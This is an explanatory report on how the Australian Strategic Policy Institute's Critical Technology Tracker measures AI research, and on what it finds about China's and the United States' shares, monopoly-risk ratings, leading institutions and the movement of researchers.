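# What the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker Found About Artificial Intelligence Research

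## How the tracker measures AI research

The Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries and institutions by their share of the world's most cited papers. In the March 2026 edition, China published more high-impact research than any other country in 69 of the 74 technologies. According to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, China had newly taken the lead in three fields, including natural language processing (computers recognising, interpreting and producing human language), which the United States had previously led by a narrow margin.

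The Strategist is the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), the Canberra think tank that makes the tracker. The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 to bring new ideas into defence and security policy, and the institute is legally a Commonwealth company, according to its *Terms of Service*. ASPI launched the tracker in March 2023 with a list of technologies drawn largely from one the government had published the year before.

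The tracker counts research papers and excludes products, company revenues and the performance of AI models. ASPI presents the result as an indicator of a country's future technology rather than its current level.

### From a database search to a national share

For each field, ASPI writes a long query of terms joined by "and", "or" and "not", and runs it on Web of Science, a commercial database of journal and conference papers. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASPI tried to find most of the relevant papers while excluding irrelevant ones. It gives the example of "microsatellite", which means a small spacecraft in space research but a stretch of repeating DNA in genetics. The search includes journal articles, conference papers and data papers, and leaves out book reviews, letters and retracted work.

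ASPI takes the most-cited 10 percent of the papers in the results for each publication year. It selects by year because a paper from 2018 has had four more years to be cited than one from 2022. It counts only citations within the Web of Science core collection. ASPI left out the separate Chinese and Russian citation indexes, among others, to limit the effect of journals whose authors favour work from their own country.

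ASPI divides credit for each high-impact paper equally among its authors, then splits an author's share again if that author lists more than one institution. For example, a paper might have five authors: three at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at Google in the United States, and one who lists both the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tsinghua. Each author's share is 0.2. China receives 0.7, with 0.6 from the three Tsinghua authors and 0.1 from half of the fifth author's share. The United States receives 0.3, with 0.2 through Google and 0.1 through MIT. In the ranking of institutions, Tsinghua receives 0.7, Google 0.2 and MIT 0.1.

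Under fractional credit, every high-impact paper adds exactly one point to the world total, regardless of how many authors it has or how far it exceeds the 10 percent citation threshold. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) rejects the simpler rule of giving every author's country or institution a full point, because that would favour papers with many authors, especially large collaborations with dozens of names. Credit depends on the address listed on the paper rather than the author's nationality, so a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in California counts for the United States.

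Finally, ASPI adds up each country's credits over five years and divides the total by the number of high-impact papers in the field to get the country's share.

The AI fields differ enormously in size, so a percentage point of share represents far more papers in some than in others. In the March 2023 edition, the query for machine learning returned 526,738 papers, of which 56,602 counted as highly cited (slightly more than a tenth, because all papers tied at the threshold are included). The query for AI algorithms and hardware accelerators returned 2,172, of which 229 counted as highly cited. One percentage point therefore represented about 566 papers in machine learning and just over two in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, where a single productive laboratory could shift a country's figure.

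ASPI also calculates an H-index for each country and institution, which is the largest number h such that h of its papers have each been cited at least h times. One highly cited paper or many rarely cited ones can't raise it much. The index pools all five years, so papers from the latest year or two rarely contribute, whereas the 10 percent rule includes the most cited papers from every year. When the two measures rank different countries first, Gaida and colleagues consider first place too close to call. The technology monopoly risk rating combines the size of the leading country's lead with the number of top institutions it has.

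### What counts as AI

ASPI now places eight fields under the heading of AI. The definitions below condense those in ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025).

| Field | What it covers | First edition with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced data analytics | Systems that draw timely conclusions from large volumes of data, often with little human input | March 2023 |
| Advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication | The design and manufacture of highly sophisticated chips, including specialised processors and stacked memory | March 2023 |
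| Adversarial AI | Attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with their training data, and defences against them | August 2024 |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | AI methods together with the special chips that run them | March 2023 |
| Computer vision | The interpretation of images and video by computers | December 2025 |
| Generative AI | Systems that learn patterns from data and create new text, images, audio, video or code | December 2025 |
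| Machine learning | Algorithms that improve automatically from data or experience | March 2023 |
| Natural language processing | Systems that recognise, interpret and produce written or spoken language | March 2023 |

The grouping is partly a matter of convenience. It includes chip design and fabrication, although many chips have nothing to do with AI. It leaves out high performance computing, which ASPI defines in terms that mention training large language models. ASPI puts advanced robotics and autonomous systems in a category with defence and space.

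In March 2023, the tracker's AI category was called "Artificial intelligence, computing and communications" and had ten fields. Five of them are still in the AI group. The other five were advanced radiofrequency communications (which includes 5G and 6G), advanced optical communications, distributed ledgers such as blockchains, protective cybersecurity and high performance computing. Any count of "AI fields led by China" from that edition may therefore include mobile networks and blockchains.

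The fields also overlap. A paper about a neural network that finds tumours in scans could match the queries for machine learning, computer vision and advanced data analytics, and would then count towards all three. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports a dataset of more than 9 million papers from 2005 to 2025 across all 74 technologies, but only 7.7 million after duplicates were removed. At least 1.3 million entries, about one in seven, were therefore repeats. ASPI removes them from its combined overview of all technologies, but not from the rankings of individual fields. Chinese leads in eight AI fields would thus amount to fewer than eight separate findings, because some of the same papers count towards several of them.

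### Four editions, not one series

| Edition | Papers published in | Technologies | Fields in the AI category |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 | 10, with computing and communications |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 8 |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 8 |

The tracker grew from 44 to 64 technologies during 2023. According to ASPI's *Our Reports*, ASPI added seven technologies in June for their relevance to AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and thirteen more in September, mostly sensors and biotechnologies. ASPI is due to add the next batch of papers, those from 2026, in June 2027.

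Some of the movement across the four rows comes from changes in how ASPI measures research, though its own articles often compare one edition with the last. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) describes the changes made for the August 2024 edition. ASPI revised the search terms, filtered out duplicate and retracted records, and regrouped some large institutions. It also expanded the dictionary that matches variant names of institutions, from about 400 corrections to more than 2,000. In December 2025 ASPI gave the dataset what it called a "full refresh".

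Such revisions affect the published counts. In the March 2023 edition, the query for advanced radiofrequency communications, then still in the AI category, found 4,273 high-impact papers from 2018 to 2022. In the August 2024 edition, no year from 2003 to 2023 has more than 805, so any five years total at most 4,025. The count for 2018 to 2022 therefore fell by at least 248, presumably because of the new search terms and stricter cleaning. Outsiders cannot tell whether the loss fell evenly on all countries.

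Neighbouring editions share most of their data. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the window moved from 2020–2024 to 2021–2025. Even without revisions, a change of leader between those editions can therefore come from a small shift in a close race. Citation evidence for the newest papers is also limited, since a paper from January 2025 had at most fifteen months to attract citations before the March 2026 edition came out.

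Places below the top two are even less stable. The number of technologies in which the United Kingdom ranked among the top five countries fell from 48 in December 2025 to 40 in April 2026. In the August 2024 edition, the third and fourth countries in natural language processing were tied at 4.2 percent and the fifth had 3.7 percent, so a small revision could reorder them.

Comparisons within one edition are safer than comparisons between editions. Since August 2024, each edition has covered two decades, and ASPI applies the same search terms to every year. The December 2025 and March 2026 editions are the most comparable, because both use the same list of 74 technologies and came after the refresh.

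### Who pays, and who can see the data

Much of the tracker's early funding was American. The US State Department and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit concerned with technological rivalry, paid for the first version together with the Australian Government, according to ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026), which covers 2022 to 2024. The State Department's money came through its Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of the defence department, did not fund the tracker, but in 2022 it shared material that helped ASPI write its search queries.

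In 2025 ASPI moved the tracker to subscriptions, which it says allow it to keep permanent analysts on the work. According to ASPI (2025), a subscription gives access to the country and institution rankings, the monopoly-risk ratings, the movement of researchers and the historical data. ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three technologies that remain free, none of them an AI field (smart materials, supercapacitors, and mesh and infrastructure independent networks). The full reports of 2023 and 2024 are still open and print the shares of the top five countries in every field. For the two later editions, the public can read only selected results, in articles in The Strategist. Subscribers cannot share the rest with the public, because the licence permits internal use only and forbids passing the data to third parties or collecting it by automated means.

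Chinese commentators have criticised ASPI's motives more than its calculations. Asia Times reported several of these criticisms after the December 2025 edition. Zhang Jingjuan, a columnist at the Chinese news site Guancha, accused ASPI of playing up China's lead to push the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia into closer security ties with Japan and South Korea. A commentator who writes as "Copper Pea" called the institute a "mouthpiece for weapon sellers and government agendas" and claimed that about 57 percent of its funding comes from defence contractors, citing only "public information".

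ASPI describes itself as non-partisan and "independent in the content of the research and in all editorial judgements". In March 2023, it stated that Australia's Department of Defence still partly funded it.

The charge about arms makers fits the tracker poorly, since ASPI names none among the project's funders. The charge about governments has more substance, because two governments with a stake in the rivalry with China paid for a study that warns of Chinese dominance and recommends more spending by China's competitors. Their funding is a good reason to judge ASPI's policy advice separately from its counts. It does not show that the counts are wrong, and the commentators whom Asia Times quotes offer no rival figures. But an institute that wanted to cause alarm would also want to find a large Chinese lead, so results that flatter China do not settle the matter in ASPI's favour.

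ASPI does not publish its search terms, so outside researchers cannot settle the question by repeating its count. Gaida and colleagues (2023) and Wong Leung and colleagues (2024) explain that countries, organisations and individuals could use the terms to manipulate later editions. The worry is reasonable, because a university that knew the terms could have its researchers work them into titles and abstracts, moving papers that were already highly cited into a field where it wanted to rank.

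The drawback is that nobody outside ASPI can repeat the first step, on which all the others depend. Anyone with access to Web of Science could apply the 10 percent rule and the fractional credit, but they would not know which papers to apply them to. For example, the query for AI algorithms and hardware accelerators found 2,172 papers in five years, while the one for machine learning found more than half a million. The first query must be far narrower than the field's name suggests, but readers cannot find out what it leaves out. A researcher could write a new query and check whether the same countries rank highest. Similar results would support the ranking, but if the results differed, the researcher could not tell which query had defined the field badly.

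## Where China and the United States stand in each AI field

China leads all eight AI fields in the March 2026 edition, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025. In August 2024, the United States still led one AI field, natural language processing. China already led computer vision and generative AI when ASPI added them in December 2025.

Four of the eight AI fields now have a high technology monopoly risk, ASPI's top rating for the concentration of research in one country. The Strategist reported high ratings for computer vision and generative AI in December 2025. According to The Strategist, machine learning and advanced data analytics also received high ratings in March 2026, when the number of high ratings across all 74 technologies rose from 33 to 41.

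China's rise in AI research is part of a wider shift. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts China's share of research output across the tracked technologies at nearly 40 percent, up from 13 percent in 2005.

### Shares field by field

The public shares end with 2019–2023, so for 2021–2025 the table gives only the leading country.

| Field | China, 2018–2022 | United States, 2018–2022 | China, 2019–2023 | United States, 2019–2023 | Leader, 2021–2025 |
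|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 17.9% | 36.5% | 15.4% | China |
| Advanced data analytics | 31.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% | 14.4% | China |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 36.6% | 13.3% | 30.9% | 14.0% | China |
| Adversarial AI | 30.9% | 25.1% | 31.1% | 19.5% | China |
| Advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication | 21.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% | 22.5% | China |
| Natural language processing | 23.6% | 25.7% | 24.1% | 24.8% | China |
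| Computer vision | not public | not public | not public | not public | China |
| Generative AI | not public | not public | not public | not public | China |

ASPI labels the countries in its printed rankings with flags, but other figures confirm that the United States came second in machine learning in 2018–2022. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) gives the three AUKUS countries a combined 24.5 percent of the field. The third-placed country had only 4.9 percent, so that total is possible only if the second-placed country, with 17.9 percent, was the United States. The same check confirms that the United States came second in advanced data analytics and in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators. No country other than China and the United States had more than 5.9 percent of any of the six fields in 2019–2023.

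China's lead in machine learning is large and fairly old. China overtook the United States in yearly share in 2017, according to The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming*. ASPI dates each overtaking using a five-year average centred on that year, so the 2017 date rests on papers from 2015 to 2019. China also leads on all machine learning papers from 2003 to 2023 combined. The field has grown so fast that recent years outweigh the early ones. Its smallest year had 845 high-impact papers and its largest had 18,778.

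According to Wong Leung and colleagues, China also passed the United States in advanced data analytics in 2017, and in adversarial AI in 2019. Adversarial AI is a much smaller field, with 977 high-impact papers in 21 years.

In AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, by contrast, China's share fell by 5.7 percentage points between the two periods, while the US share rose slightly. The field had no more than 90 high-impact papers in any year up to 2023, so the fall amounts to at most about 26 papers over five years. ASPI also changed its search terms between the periods. Wong Leung and colleagues did not give a year in which China passed the United States because they considered the field too small.

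China took the lead in chip design from the United States in the August 2024 edition. In 2003 the United States published 35 times as much high-impact research in the field as China. Wong Leung and colleagues say in one passage that China overtook the United States in 2020, and elsewhere that it did so in 2021. China led by 1.9 percentage points in 2019–2023, which amounts to at most 17 papers over five years, because the field has never had more than 182 high-impact papers in a year. The United States still has the larger total since 2003, and Wong Leung and colleagues expect it to keep that advantage beyond 2030.

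### The change of lead in natural language processing

The United States dominated research on natural language processing for most of the 2000s and 2010s, and China was not among the top five countries in 2003–2007. Both countries began to publish much more after 2010, when researchers improved recurrent neural networks (which process text as a sequence) and ways of representing words as lists of numbers. China's output grew faster. The US lead shrank from 2.1 points in 2018–2022 to 0.7 points in 2019–2023, a gap of at most 38 papers over those five years.

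China moved into first place when the papers of 2025 replaced those of 2020. The size of its lead is not public.

China took the lead slightly sooner than ASPI had projected. Wong Leung and colleagues extended the 2010–2023 trends and expected the two countries' yearly rates to cross in 2024, but the five-year period in which China took the lead is centred on 2023. (They also write that China reached parity by 2021, presumably because the yearly counts converged before the fitted trend lines did.) In genetic engineering, where China also took the lead in the same edition, they had not expected the crossing until 2027. China may have sped up, or ASPI's 2025 refresh of the dataset may have changed the figures.

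The United States was well ahead in natural language processing in 2023 when all high-impact papers since 2003 are counted, partly because of its older papers. It was projected to stay ahead on that measure through 2030.

### How the monopoly risk rating works

ASPI rates every technology low by default. For a medium rating, the leading country must have at least five of the world's top ten institutions in the field and a lead ratio (its share divided by the runner-up's) of at least 2. A high rating requires at least eight institutions and a ratio of at least 3. A technology is therefore still rated low if the leading country has 2.5 times the runner-up's share but only four of the top ten institutions.

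The table applies these thresholds to the AI fields. Each cell gives the leading country's number of institutions in the top ten, the lead ratio and the resulting rating.

| Field | 2018–2022 | 2019–2023 | 2021–2025, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 7; 1.85; low | 9; 2.4; medium | high |
| Advanced data analytics | 8; 2.02; medium | 9; 2.3; medium | high |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 7; 2.76; medium | 6; 2.2; medium | below high |
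| Adversarial AI | 7; 1.23; low | 7; 1.6; low | below high |
| Advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication | 4; 1.14; low (US lead) | 4; 1.1; low | below high |
| Natural language processing | 5; 1.09; low (US lead) | 6; 1.0; low (US lead) | below high |
| Computer vision | not in the tracker | not in the tracker | high |
| Generative AI | not in the tracker | not in the tracker | high |

In 2018–2022, China had seven of the top ten institutions in machine learning, enough for a medium rating. The field was rated low because China's share was only 1.85 times the US share, and a medium rating requires a ratio of at least 2. In advanced data analytics, China had eight of the top ten institutions, enough for a high rating, but its ratio was only just high enough for medium. If the US share had been 0.3 percentage points larger, the ratio would have fallen below 2 and the field would have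 been rated low.

A rating can also rise when the leader's share barely changes. In adversarial AI, China's share went from 30.9 to 31.1 percent between the two periods, while the US share fell from 25.1 to 19.5 percent, raising the lead ratio from 1.23 to 1.6. If the US share fell further, to 15.5 percent, and nothing else changed, the field would be rated medium.

In machine learning, China's share rose and the US share fell, with the US decline having the larger effect on the ratio of China's share to the US share. China's gain alone would have raised the ratio from 1.85 to 2.04, and the US decline alone would have raised it to 2.16. For the ratio to reach 3 from the 2019–2023 figures, China's share would have had to rise to 46.2 percent with the US share unchanged, or the US share would have had to fall to about 12.2 percent with China's unchanged. The ratio passed 3 by 2021–2025, but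 the public results do not show how much of the increase came from each country's share.

A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer papers, and the rating does not distinguish between the possible causes. If a field doubles from 1,000 high-impact papers to 2,000 and the United States goes from 200 to 300, its share drops from 20 to 15 percent even though its output has grown by half. The US share would also fall if American researchers moved work into classified or commercial laboratories, which Wong Leung and colleagues think has happened in some sensitive fields.

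The count of institutions depends partly on what ASPI treats as one institution. In August 2024 it split the University of California system, until then the top institution in machine learning, into its separate universities. In the same edition, China's count in machine learning rose from seven to nine. The field was rated medium, and seven would also have been enough for that, so the split did not affect the rating at the time. A high rating requires eight.

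The choice of countries to compare matters even more. In 2018–2022, the AUKUS countries had a combined share of 23.0 percent in advanced data analytics and 19.3 percent in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators. Measured against those shares, China's lead ratios would have been about 1.4 and 1.9, and both fields' ratings would have dropped from medium to low. In adversarial AI, the three countries together were ahead of China, with 33.7 percent. Wong Leung and colleagues note that counting the European Union as one country can also change ratings. Whether it makes sense to combine countries depends on how freely they share people and results, which the tracker does not measure.

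### Is AI hardware a fifth high-risk field?

ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot*, an undated datasheet, rates the monopoly risk in "AI hardware and accelerators" as high for 2021–2025. This conflicts with the March 2026 results, which cover the same years. The Strategist counted four high-risk AI fields in March: the two that already had the rating in December and the two that had just received it. AI algorithms and hardware accelerators must therefore have been rated below high then.

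A later revision is the most likely explanation. On its *Research* page of frequently asked questions, ASPI says that it regularly updates the data and will periodically refine its search terms. Any revision before the June 2027 update would still be labelled 2021–2025. The field is also small enough for a revision to make a noticeable difference.

It would still have been a large change, since in 2019–2023 China had six of the top ten institutions and a ratio of 2.2. The datasheet could also contain a mistake or describe a narrower field, as its title leaves out "algorithms". Four high ratings is the correct count for March 2026, and a fifth since then is plausible but unconfirmed.

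### Whether "monopoly" is the right word

China produced 36.5 percent of high-impact machine learning papers in 2019–2023, and other countries produced almost two-thirds. A laboratory in California can also read a paper from Beijing as soon as it appears. China therefore doesn't have a monopoly on published AI research in the ordinary sense, which would mean being the only seller and being able to refuse to sell.

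The rating also doesn't require the leading country to have a minimum share. In August 2024 ASPI gave a high rating to drones, swarming and collaborative robots, where China had 38.4 percent. The ratio reached 3.7 because the runner-up had only 10.3 percent and many other countries divided the rest. A field with one large producer and dozens of small ones can therefore get the same rating as a field in which one country publishes nearly everything.

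ASPI defends the rating as "a leading indicator for potential future dominance in technology capability". Gaida and colleagues worry that extreme concentration of expertise could threaten other countries' access to key technologies, and point to the Chinese government's willingness to withhold supplies from countries it wants to punish. This concern is partly justified, because papers leave out much of what experienced researchers know, and a country with few specialists may struggle to use research it can freely read. A government could also restrict publication later.

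But research is only the first step toward the danger that Gaida and colleagues describe. China would also have to turn its results into products and manufacture them efficiently before it could control supply, and the rating measures neither of these steps.

"Monopoly risk" is a defensible name for an early warning, although "research concentration" would describe the measurement better. The Strategist's March 2026 article goes further, calling China's lead in the 41 high-rated technologies "now monopolistic". For machine learning, meeting the thresholds means only that China publishes at least three times as much high-impact research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the top ten institutions.

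## Leading institutions and the movement of AI researchers

The University of California ranked first in machine learning in 2018–2022. In 2019–2023 the top five institutions were all Chinese. The change came partly from China's rising share of the research and partly from ASPI's decision to count the university's campuses separately.

### The leading institutions

The table's ranks for 2018–2022 come from Gaida and colleagues, and its ranks for 2019–2023 come from Wong Leung and colleagues, The Strategist and Computer Weekly's *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a government research body with more than a hundred institutes, and IMEC is a Belgian chip research centre.

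| Field | 2018–2022 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | University of California first, Chinese Academy of Sciences second | Top five all Chinese, with Tsinghua second |
| Advanced data analytics | Chinese Academy of Sciences first | Chinese Academy of Sciences first, Huazhong University of Science and Technology second, Xidian University third |
| Natural language processing | Google first, Microsoft tenth | Google first, Chinese Academy of Sciences second, Tsinghua third, Meta seventh, Microsoft eighth |
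| Advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication | University of California first | Georgia Institute of Technology first, IMEC fifth, Tsinghua ninth |

Wong Leung and colleagues count nine Chinese institutions among the top ten in advanced data analytics, with Iran's Islamic Azad University in seventh place. Computer Weekly wrote that all ten were Chinese.

American companies do best in natural language processing, where they took three of the top ten places in 2019–2023. Microsoft led the field in 2011–2015. According to Wong Leung and colleagues, Google expanded its research from 2012 and had the highest output of high-impact papers from 2017 to 2022. This suggests that another institution passed it in 2023. IBM is less prominent in AI. Its American and Swiss laboratories tied for 11th place by H-index in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators in 2018–2022, and Gaida and colleagues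 note that IBM might have ranked higher if they had counted the two together. IBM came first in quantum computing, which is outside the AI group, in 2019–2023.

No company from mainland China ranked in the top 20 in any AI field in 2019–2023. Across all 64 technologies, the only companies from outside the United States to reach a top 20 were the British division of Toshiba and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Companies can keep their best research unpublished, so a low rank is weak evidence about the quality of their technology.

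ASPI has not published its later AI rankings of institutions, but China must have had at least eight of the top ten institutions in each of the four AI fields rated as having a high monopoly risk in 2021–2025. Across all 74 technologies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked first in 30, according to The Strategist. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University was the strongest institution outside China, with top-ten places in 17 technologies. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the strongest in the United States, had them in eight.

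Other university rankings also put Tsinghua first in AI. In the 2026 CSRankings, which compare computer science departments by their papers at selective conferences, Tsinghua came first, Peking University second and Carnegie Mellon University third, and seven of the top ten were Chinese (Ngo, 2026, *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI*). Tsinghua has also produced more of the 100 most cited AI papers than any other university, according to Fortune (2025), a much stricter test than ASPI's 10 percent threshold.

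### What counts as one institution

In the March 2023 edition, ASPI counted the ten campuses of the University of California as one institution, and did the same with the 23 Indian Institutes of Technology and the 116 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2024 it counted the Californian campuses and the Indian institutes separately, but still counted the academy as one institution.

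Splitting a university into its campuses can change the ranking of institutions, but it leaves every country's share unchanged because the same papers still count for the same country. Suppose a university with ten campuses has 400 points in a field, and its largest campus has 90. As a single institution, the university ranks above a rival with 150 points. After a split, every campus ranks below that rival. If no campus is large enough for the top ten, the university's country loses a place there and the institution in 11th place moves up. A country can also gain places from a split if two or more campuses make the top ten.

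The split therefore helps explain why the top five in machine learning included no American institution in 2019–2023. It explains at most one of the two top-ten places China gained in the field between the editions, because the University of California had held only one.

According to its *Methodology*, ASPI wanted its list to show which institution actually does the research, and to match more closely the list the journal Nature uses for its rankings. Some of the changes broke up American institutions, but in the same edition ASPI also merged several American medical research institutes into the National Institutes of Health.

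ASPI's reason for splitting the University of California applies at least as well to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 69,000 employees and institutes across China. Both are single organisations, so the academy's status as one body under China's cabinet doesn't justify treating it differently. Wong Leung and colleagues themselves attribute the academy's dominance to its "sheer size". ASPI also lists ten of the academy's institutes individually in a separate dataset on Chinese universities' links to the military, according to the University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025).

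Other rankings also depend on whether they include the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the 2026 Nature Index, which covers research well beyond AI, Harvard ranks second among universities, behind Zhejiang University. It drops to third if the list includes the academy, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Forget DeepSeek. China’s real ‘Sputnik moment’ is happening on campus*.

The academy's first place in advanced data analytics therefore reflects the combined output of its institutes, any one of which might rank well below Huazhong or Xidian. Counting the institutes separately would lower China's number of top-ten institutions in any field by at most one. China had nine of the top ten in both machine learning and advanced data analytics in 2019–2023, so it would have kept at least eight. But losing one place could lower a March 2026 rating from high to medium if China had exactly eight top-ten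 institutions in one of the four AI fields rated high.

### How ASPI follows researchers

A separate part of the tracker, the Talent Tracker, follows researchers from their first degree to their current job. For the March 2023 edition, ASPI began with researchers who wrote the most cited 25 percent of papers in each field, because the usual 10 percent would have left too few people in the smaller fields. It included only the first ten people listed on each paper, so that very large collaborations would not distort the results.

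ASPI takes the country of each author's most recent employer from Web of Science, using the first employer if an author lists several. Many authors also list an ORCID identifier, which links to a public profile that researchers largely fill in themselves. ASPI takes the countries of their first and postgraduate degrees from that profile. If a researcher has both a master's degree and a doctorate, ASPI uses the doctorate. If they have two doctorates, it uses the more recent one.

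ASPI can follow only researchers whose profiles give a country for both degrees. Gaida and colleagues report how many authors remained at each step.

| Field | Authors | Authors with an ORCID identifier | Authors with a complete record | Complete records as a share of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 349,189 | 85,432 | 14,605 | 4.2% |
| Natural language processing | 32,701 | 6,697 | 1,112 | 3.4% |
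| Advanced data analytics | 27,836 | 6,339 | 1,117 | 4.0% |
| Advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication | 8,177 | 1,929 | 332 | 4.1% |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 2,594 | 572 | 116 | 4.5% |

Elsewhere in the same report, Gaida and colleagues put the machine learning sample at 14,525. Either number is large, but the sample isn't random, so it could still be badly skewed. Suppose two countries each employ 1,000 authors, and 6 percent have complete profiles in the first country but only 3 percent in the second. The sample would contain 60 people from the first and 30 from the second, so the first would seem to employ twice as many researchers. Gaida and colleagues give completion rates by field but not by country, so readers cannot correct for such a difference.

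The data also contain no nationalities. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Boston starts out in the United States.

### Where AI researchers train and work

In machine learning, according to Gaida and colleagues, the United States gained researchers at the postgraduate stage and then lost a significant share of them to jobs in China, South Korea, the European Union and elsewhere. Almost half of China's researchers, by contrast, went abroad for postgraduate training, mostly to the United States, but China gained researchers at the employment stage in every field of the AI category.

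Gaida and colleagues say that many of the Chinese researchers who trained abroad went home. This is plausible, but the published charts cannot confirm it, because they show only total flows between countries at each stage. As Gaida and colleagues point out, a chart would look the same if the Chinese students had all stayed in the United States and American researchers had moved to China.

The balance of employment differed between fields in 2023:

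- In AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, China employed more than twice the US fraction of researchers.
- In natural language processing and in chip design, the United States employed more than China.
- In advanced data analytics, the two countries were level.

The Chinese lead in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators is based on only 116 people, so each percentage point represents about one researcher. The results for natural language processing and advanced data analytics are based on more than 1,100 people each, so chance is less likely to distort them, but gaps in the profiles could distort them just as much.

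India lost many researchers in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators to postgraduate courses in the United States, Singapore and Europe, but far fewer in machine learning. South Korea lost some graduates to the United States in both fields but kept most of those who completed postgraduate training.

The August 2024 edition suggests that the United States was still attracting postgraduates. In advanced data analytics, 180 of the leading researchers had earned their first degree in China and 125 in the United States, according to Computer Weekly. At the postgraduate stage, the number in the United States rose to 226, while the number in China fell to 88, below the European Union's 145. Some flows between countries were tiny, such as the three researchers who went from China to the United Kingdom.

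### More researchers in the United States, more papers from China

In December 2025, ASPI found that the United States employed the largest share of the researchers behind both the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent of papers from 2020 to 2024. China and the European Union were nearly tied for second, with China slightly ahead in the top 1 percent, according to The Strategist. These results cover all 74 technologies, and The Strategist published no separate figure for AI.

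In the same edition, China led in high-impact papers in 66 of the 74 technologies. Both results can be correct, because the Talent Tracker counts people and the country ranking counts papers. Suppose 100 researchers in China each write three high-impact papers alone, and 200 researchers in the United States each write one. The United States has twice as many researchers, but China has 300 points to its 200. Team size has a similar effect. A paper by ten researchers in the United States can add ten people to the US total in the Talent Tracker, but only one point in the ranking of papers.

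The two measures also count moves and second jobs differently. If a researcher wrote four papers in Beijing, then moved to Boston and published a fifth, China would receive credit for the first four, while the Talent Tracker would place the researcher in the United States. If a researcher has posts in both countries, each country receives half of that author's credit, but the Talent Tracker assigns the researcher entirely to the employer listed first.

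Missing profiles could matter more than any of this. If American researchers complete their ORCID profiles more often than Chinese researchers do, the Talent Tracker will overstate the US share, and China could actually have the larger one. ASPI could test this, because Web of Science also gives an employer's address for authors without complete profiles. Counting them all would be harder, because many researchers share a name and only the ORCID identifier distinguishes them, but a rough count would show whether the sample over-represents one country. Until ASPI publishes such a check, the December 2025 finding is weak evidence that the United States employs more leading researchers than China.

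### Other counts of AI researchers

Studies of conference authors avoid the ORCID problem. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2019. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025) reports the institute's estimate that Chinese researchers made up nearly one-third of the world's top AI talent and that most of them worked for American companies and universities. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from almost three-fifths in 2019 to two-fifths in 2022, though the country still employed the most. These counts, which end in 2022, support a shrinking American lead in AI researchers.

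Most Chinese researchers who already work in the United States seem to stay. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at US organisations and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three were elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

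This is compatible with the losses ASPI found, because ASPI measured moves between a postgraduate degree and a job, while Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already at American organisations. Anyone who went home straight after a doctorate and before 2019 would count as a loss in ASPI's data but be missing from Sheehan and Zhuang's. Their result is also weak evidence about Chinese students who finished their degrees more recently, under stricter US immigration policy.

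Research on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found much more movement back to China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the core research team in 2024 as "all local", with nobody who had trained or worked extensively abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart examined the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's five main technical papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The Hoover Institution reported that Johnston and Zegart could trace the careers of 201 of the researchers, of whom 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 had American employers. Forty-nine had held a research position in the United States, most of them for a year or less.

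About a quarter of the listed authors had American experience, so Liang's description does not fit the full list, though it may fit a smaller core team. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, an update by Johnston and Zegart, found that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen authors had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were the most cited group.

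The results differ largely because the studies chose their researchers differently. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people at American organisations and found most of them in the United States, while Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company and found most of them in China. Neither study gives the general rate at which Chinese AI researchers return home.

China's dependence on foreign training is easier to estimate across many technologies than in AI alone. Gaida and colleagues found that researchers with postgraduate training in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States wrote one-fifth of China's high-impact papers in 2018–2022. Osmonbekov reports that Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied nearly 14 million Chinese patents and found that fewer than one in ten of those in critical technologies involved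 an inventor who had worked in the United States. Although one figure covers foreign study and the other foreign work, both suggest that researchers with no such experience now do most of China's work in these technologies.

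## What a lead in cited papers shows about AI capability
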